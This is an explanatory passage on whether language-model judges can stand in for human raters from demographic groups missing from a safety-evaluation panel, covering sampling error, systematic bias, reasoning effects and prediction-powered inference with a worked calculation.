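Many items have no ratings from members of small demographic groups, and an evaluator might ask a language model to estimate them. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for doing so in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked language models what percentage of women, men or nonbinary people would find each of 120 comments toxic, and compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 members of the group. For women, one estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of ratings from three to five women.

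A single person's rating is a poor guide to a group, even if the person belongs to it. If 30% of a group would call an item unsafe, an estimate from four members is typically off by 23 percentage points. A language model doesn't have to be very accurate to match that, so its estimate may well be better than one based on one or two human ratings of the item.

This advantage can disappear when the evaluator averages over many items. Suppose that 30% of a group would call each of 1,000 items unsafe, and that a different member of the group rates each one. A single rating is a poor estimate of the group's view of an item, but the average of all 1,000 has a standard error of only 1.4 points. If a language model overestimates the group's unsafe share by 10 points on every item, the measured harm rate will be 10 points too high however many items the model rates. Amin and colleagues found that some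 of the models they tested tended to overestimate toxicity. They also expect language models to do worse on rare groups and on combinations of attributes, the groups that panels most often lack.

More reasoning does not reliably help models predict human ratings. Amin and colleagues found that it could make estimates worse, because the models began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's reactions. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2026) found that models trained to reason towards checkable answers became worse at predicting disagreement among annotators, although simple step-by-step prompts helped some other models.

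A safer approach uses the judge for every item and corrects it with human ratings of a random sample. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and in its simplest form the calculation is

corrected rate = judge's rate on all items + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose a judge calls 40% of 10,000 responses unsafe, and 41% of a sample of 500. If human raters call 30.3% of the sample unsafe, the corrected rate is 40 − (41 − 30.3) = 29.3%. If weighting the panel raises the human rate to 33.9%, the corrected rate rises to 32.9%. Any change in the human rate changes the corrected rate by the same amount, so this method needs a representative panel as much as a purely human evaluation does.

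*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive three age groups found a set of texts. When the estimates relied on the model alone, their confidence intervals contained the correct value only 11.7% of the time. Telling the model to answer as a member of the age group raised this to 13.3%. Two methods that combined the model's answers with human ratings, one of them prediction-powered inference, raised it to 95%.

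An automated judge's predicted ratings can reduce the number of human ratings an evaluator needs, but they are a poor substitute for ratings from a group that the panel doesn't include. Without any ratings from that group, the evaluator can't measure the judge's error for the group or correct the group's estimated harm rate.
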